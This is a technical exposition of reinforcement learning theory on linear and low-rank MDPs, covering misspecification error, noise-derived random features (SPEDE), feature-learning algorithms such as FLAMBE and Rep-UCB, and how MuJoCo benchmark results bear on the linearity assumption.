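They show that LSVI-UCB still works if the learner knows ζ and increases β in episode k to a constant times H(d√ι + ζ√(dk)). Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most

√(d³H³T) + ζdHT

The second term grows in proportion to T because more data can't remove the error caused by a wrong model. Per episode, it is ζdH². With ζ = 0.001, d = 50 and H = 20, this equals 20, the maximum total reward in an episode. Reducing this bound on the loss to 1 would require ζ = 0.00005.

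A closer look at the regression improves this. The mean of each label now differs from a linear function by an error b_i of up to about ζH, and these errors don't average out. After k observations, they change the prediction at φ by

|Σ_i φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i b_i| ≤ ζH·√k·√(Σ_i (φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i)²) ≤ ζH·√k·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because Λ is at least Σφ_iφ_iᵀ. Jin and colleagues use the looser factor √(dk) instead of √k. With √k, the extra regret is of order ζ√d·HT, or about 2.8 per episode in the example. The ELEANOR algorithm achieves the same order because the inherent Bellman error is at most about ζH. Planning with a simulator and a G-optimal design also achieves this order.

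All these guarantees are useful only if ζ is very small, which requires d ≥ S in problems with predictable actions. Suppose that for every state there is a state-action pair that leads to it with probability at least q, where q > ½. Taking one such pair for each state gives an S-by-S matrix of transition probabilities whose diagonal entries are at least q and whose other entries in each row add up to at most 1 − q. An approximation with misspecification ζ changes the entries of a row by at most 2ζ in total. If ζ < q − ½, each diagonal entry of the approximation is still larger than the absolute values of the other entries in its row combined. Such a matrix is always invertible, so the approximation has rank S and needs d ≥ S.

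In a gridworld where moves succeed with probability 0.9, any linear model with fewer than S features therefore has an approximation error ζ of at least 0.4, which is too large for the model to work even as an approximation. The bound holds despite the random landings because each cell can still be reached with probability above ½.

Spread-out next states can help, but the transitions still have to be linear in the features. In an earlier variant of the 1,000-state example, the chance of moving to states 501 to 1,000 was p(2−p) instead of p. The best straight line in p is off by up to 1/8, so ζ = 0.125 and the guarantee is useless for long episodes. Adding p² as a third feature makes the transitions exactly linear again.

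### Noise produces features

Engineers often model a physical system as a known or learnable function plus noise:

s′ = f(s,a) + ε

Here s is a list of n numbers, and ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Free Lunch from the Noise* that the transitions of such a system are exactly linear in a set of features, however complicated f is, but that the set is infinite.

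The probability density of the next state is proportional to exp(−‖s′ − f(s,a)‖²/(2σ²)). A standard identity from Fourier analysis writes this as an average of products:

exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) = E[√2 cos(ωᵀx + b) · √2 cos(ωᵀy + b)]

The average is over normally distributed vectors ω with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate and over angles b uniform between 0 and 2π. The formula holds because the product of cosines can be written as cos(ωᵀ(x − y)) + cos(ωᵀ(x + y) + 2b). Averaging over b removes the second term, and averaging the first over ω gives the left-hand side. With x = f(s,a) and y = s′, each choice of ω and b gives one feature, √2 cos(ωᵀf(s,a) + b), and one matching function of s′. The sum over d features in a linear MDP then becomes an average over infinitely many. The reward can be one more feature. Similar formulas exist for some other kinds of noise, such as Laplace and Cauchy.

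A computer can use only finitely many features. Ren, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Control via Finite-dimensional Spectral Dynamic Embedding*, draw m values of ω at random and keep only their features. For discounted problems, they bound the resulting error in a policy's action-value function by a quantity of order

C/((1−γ)²√m)

This is an average error over the states the policy visits, not a bound for every state. The proof can't treat the shortened model as an MDP, because its "probabilities" can be negative and need not sum to 1.

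The constant C arises because a cosine has infinite total mass over an unbounded state space, so it doesn't define a finite measure. Ren and colleagues multiply the measures by a wide normal density with standard deviation σ/α, for some α between 0 and 1, and compensate in the features. C is the largest value of the compensating factor,

exp(α²‖f(s,a)‖²/(2(1−α²)σ²))/αⁿ

For the robot arm, n is 14. If each angle and speed ranges from −1 to 1 and σ is 0.01, C is above 10^22 for every choice of α, and the bound is informative only when m exceeds C².

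A very large number of features is unavoidable if the whole transition distribution has to be right. Dividing each of the arm's 14 coordinates into 50 intervals of width 4σ = 0.04 gives 50^14, or about 6 × 10^23, cells. If f sends some state-action pair to the centre of a cell, the next state lands in that cell with probability 0.9545^14, or about 0.52. The matrix argument for the gridworld then applies with cells in place of states. If f reaches the centre of every cell, a linear model needs at least 6 × 10^23 features, and so does any approximation with ζ below 0.02. The 120 features proposed earlier for the arm are far too few to make its transitions linear.

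A system with one coordinate and more noise needs fewer features. By the same argument, the cart on the track needs only ten features if its noise has σ = 0.1, and a few dozen give a close fit. Noise-based features are most convincing for systems with few coordinates and a lot of randomness. As σ shrinks to 0, the number of features required grows without limit, consistent with the result for deterministic transitions.

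The function f may also be unknown. The algorithm in *A Free Lunch from the Noise*, called SPEDE, keeps a probability distribution over candidate functions. In each episode it draws one candidate, computes its features, plans with them, plays the resulting policy and updates the distribution with the new data. Ren and colleagues prove that its regret, averaged over the initial distribution, is of order

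√(H²T · log N · E)

log N measures the size of the candidate class. E, the class's "eluder dimension", is roughly the largest number of observations in a row that can each be surprising given the earlier ones. If f is linear in k known features, the regret is of order Hk√T. The number of cosine features doesn't appear in the bound because the learner estimates f rather than a weight for each cosine. However, the bound assumes that the learner plans optimally for each candidate it draws, and a huge number of features makes planning difficult.

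### When the learner has to find the features

Suppose the state of the repairable machine is a photograph of it. There are astronomically many possible photographs, but each shows either a working or a worn machine. The next photograph comes from one of two distributions, so two features are enough for the transitions, and a third covers the reward. U is enormous, so Lee and Oh's bound does not rule this out. But the learner cannot compute these features because it does not know which photographs show a worn machine.

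If the transitions and rewards are linear in features φ that the learner doesn't know, the problem is a low-rank MDP. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-step example to show how much harder learning is without φ. The learner starts in one of M states at random and chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other to a bad state with no reward. The good action varies from state to state without any pattern. The rank is 2, because φ(s,a) can be (1, 0) for a good action and (0, 1) for a bad one. A learner with these features would need very few episodes. Without them, it has to try an action in each state, and after M/2 episodes its policy's expected reward is still at least 1/8 below the best with probability at least 1/8.

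Low rank alone is therefore not enough, so theorists also assume that the learner has a list Φ of candidate feature maps that includes the true one. The data needed should then grow with log|Φ|. In the example, the list must allow for every pattern of good actions, so it has 2^M entries and log|Φ| is proportional to M.

The number of actions also matters here, unlike in a linear MDP. If each of M states has A actions and only one good action, the learner needs on the order of MA episodes, while log|Φ| is only M log A. Any bound on the number of episodes must therefore include an additional factor that grows with A.

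FLAMBE was the first algorithm for general low-rank MDPs that avoids going through the candidates one by one. It needs candidates for μ as well as φ, and works in rounds:

1. Play the current exploration policy up to step h, take a random action and record the transition. Repeat for every step.
2. Among all the candidates, choose the φ and μ that give the recorded transitions the highest probability.
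3. In the learned model, search for policies whose feature vectors point in directions that the earlier policies cover poorly, as measured by the elliptical norm.
4. Mix these policies into a new exploration policy and start the next round.

The resulting model is accurate along the path of every policy, so it can be used with any reward function. Steps 2 and 3 use two subroutines, one that finds the most likely model and one that draws samples from it.

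Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, use the same subroutines but combine feature learning with optimistic exploration for a given reward. Their algorithm, Rep-UCB, needs far less data. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, including log|Φ|, and H stands for 1/(1−γ) in the Rep-UCB row.

| Algorithm | Samples | With d = A = H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
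|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰ | 10^48 |
| FLAMBE, features restricted to probabilities | L⁵A⁵H¹¹/ε³ | 10^24 if L = 10 |
| Rep-UCB | d⁴A²H⁵/ε² | 10^13 |

The comparison is rough because ε bounds the error in the transition probabilities in FLAMBE but the loss of reward in Rep-UCB. In the middle row, L is the number of hidden categories from which next states come. Agarwal and colleagues prove that L can be exponentially larger than d. The ring of four positions described earlier was a small example of this gap between signed measures and probabilities.

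Finding the most likely model is hard in practice because the learned probabilities must sum to 1 for every state-action pair. Later algorithms replaced this step with contrastive learning, which trains the features to distinguish the true next state from other states.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, add a constraint, such as a minimum level of safety, to the learner's goal. Their algorithm needs candidates for φ but not for μ. It searches for the function of the next state whose expected value is hardest to predict linearly from the current features. Then it picks the features that best predict all the functions found so far, and repeats. With the resulting features it runs LSVI-UCB, raising the weight on the constraint whenever its estimates fall short of the required level. Both the regret and the total violation are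 of order

d²H³A^(3/2)K^(3/4)/g

where g is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. For d = H = A = 10 and g = 1, this bound is below HK only after about 10^22 episodes. It also leaves out the 2H additional episodes that the learner plays per round to collect data for the features. With known features, the corresponding rate is √K. Whether that rate is possible with unknown features is open, and no lower bound matches K^(3/4).

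A learner may instead have several feature maps that are all correct, such as the outputs of different sensors on a robot. In *Provably Efficient Representation Selection in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2021) let the learner compute an optimistic value estimate with each map and use the smallest one for each state-action pair. Every estimate is at least as high as the true value, so the smallest is the closest to it. They study the narrower case in which the learner also knows features of the next state. The regret stops growing with K if the best action is clearly better than the others and if, for every pair, some map has a feature vector in the span of those that the best policy visits.

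### What benchmark scores reveal about the assumption

Ren and colleagues tested SPEDE on ten control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A neural network learns f, and the value function uses cosine features of its output. The algorithm keeps these features fixed and trains only a linear layer on top of them, so the experiment tests whether features learned from the dynamics are enough to represent values. A separate neural network chooses the actions.

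The next table compares the average scores over four runs with the best of three model-based methods (ME-TRPO and two versions of PETS) and with deep successor features, another way of learning features. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Best model-based method | Deep successor features | SPEDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −12.3 | −16.8 | −7.2 |
| Pendulum | 177.3 | 168.6 | 169.5 |
| Ant | 130.0 | 768.1 | 806.2 |
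| Hopper | 205.8 | 548.9 | 732.2 |
| Slim humanoid | 355.1 | 533.8 | 986.4 |
| Walker | −0.8 | 165.6 | 501.6 |

SPEDE is ahead on most tasks, but some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper the standard deviations are about 250 for both feature-learning methods, and on Ant the gap of 38 is less than one standard deviation.

A second version, SPEDE-REG, drops the requirement that values be linear in fixed features. It takes soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose value function is a full neural network, and adds a penalty that pushes the network's features to predict the dynamics. This raised SAC's score by 695 on Hopper, 1,876 on the slim humanoid and 2,000 on the full humanoid. The two humanoid gains are each about twice the linear version's total score, which was 986 and 887 respectively. Ren and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks don't fully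 satisfy the model's assumptions and that using a finite set of random features may reduce accuracy. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network improved the results.

These scores are weak evidence that the transitions are linear in a few features. In MuJoCo's deterministic physics, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. By the gridworld argument, no linear model with a practical number of features comes close to such transitions. Features that predict the next state evidently help estimate values, but they can do so without satisfying the definition of a linear MDP.

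Good results from a linear layer on learned features are also weak evidence that a problem fits the model. The last layer of an ordinary deep value network is linear too, and training adapts the features below it to the current policy. In a linear MDP, one fixed set of features has to represent the values of every policy. SPEDE uses fixed features, so it comes closer to testing this requirement than SAC does, and it did best on the simple tasks.

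Experiments with newer methods also often depart from the theory. Liu and colleagues use a contrastive substitute for their feature search and state that their theorem doesn't cover it. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the finite-rank assumption strong because it limits which dynamics the model can express. The paper therefore also derives features for models with hidden variables and for energy-based models, in which the probability of a next state is proportional to the exponential of a learned score.
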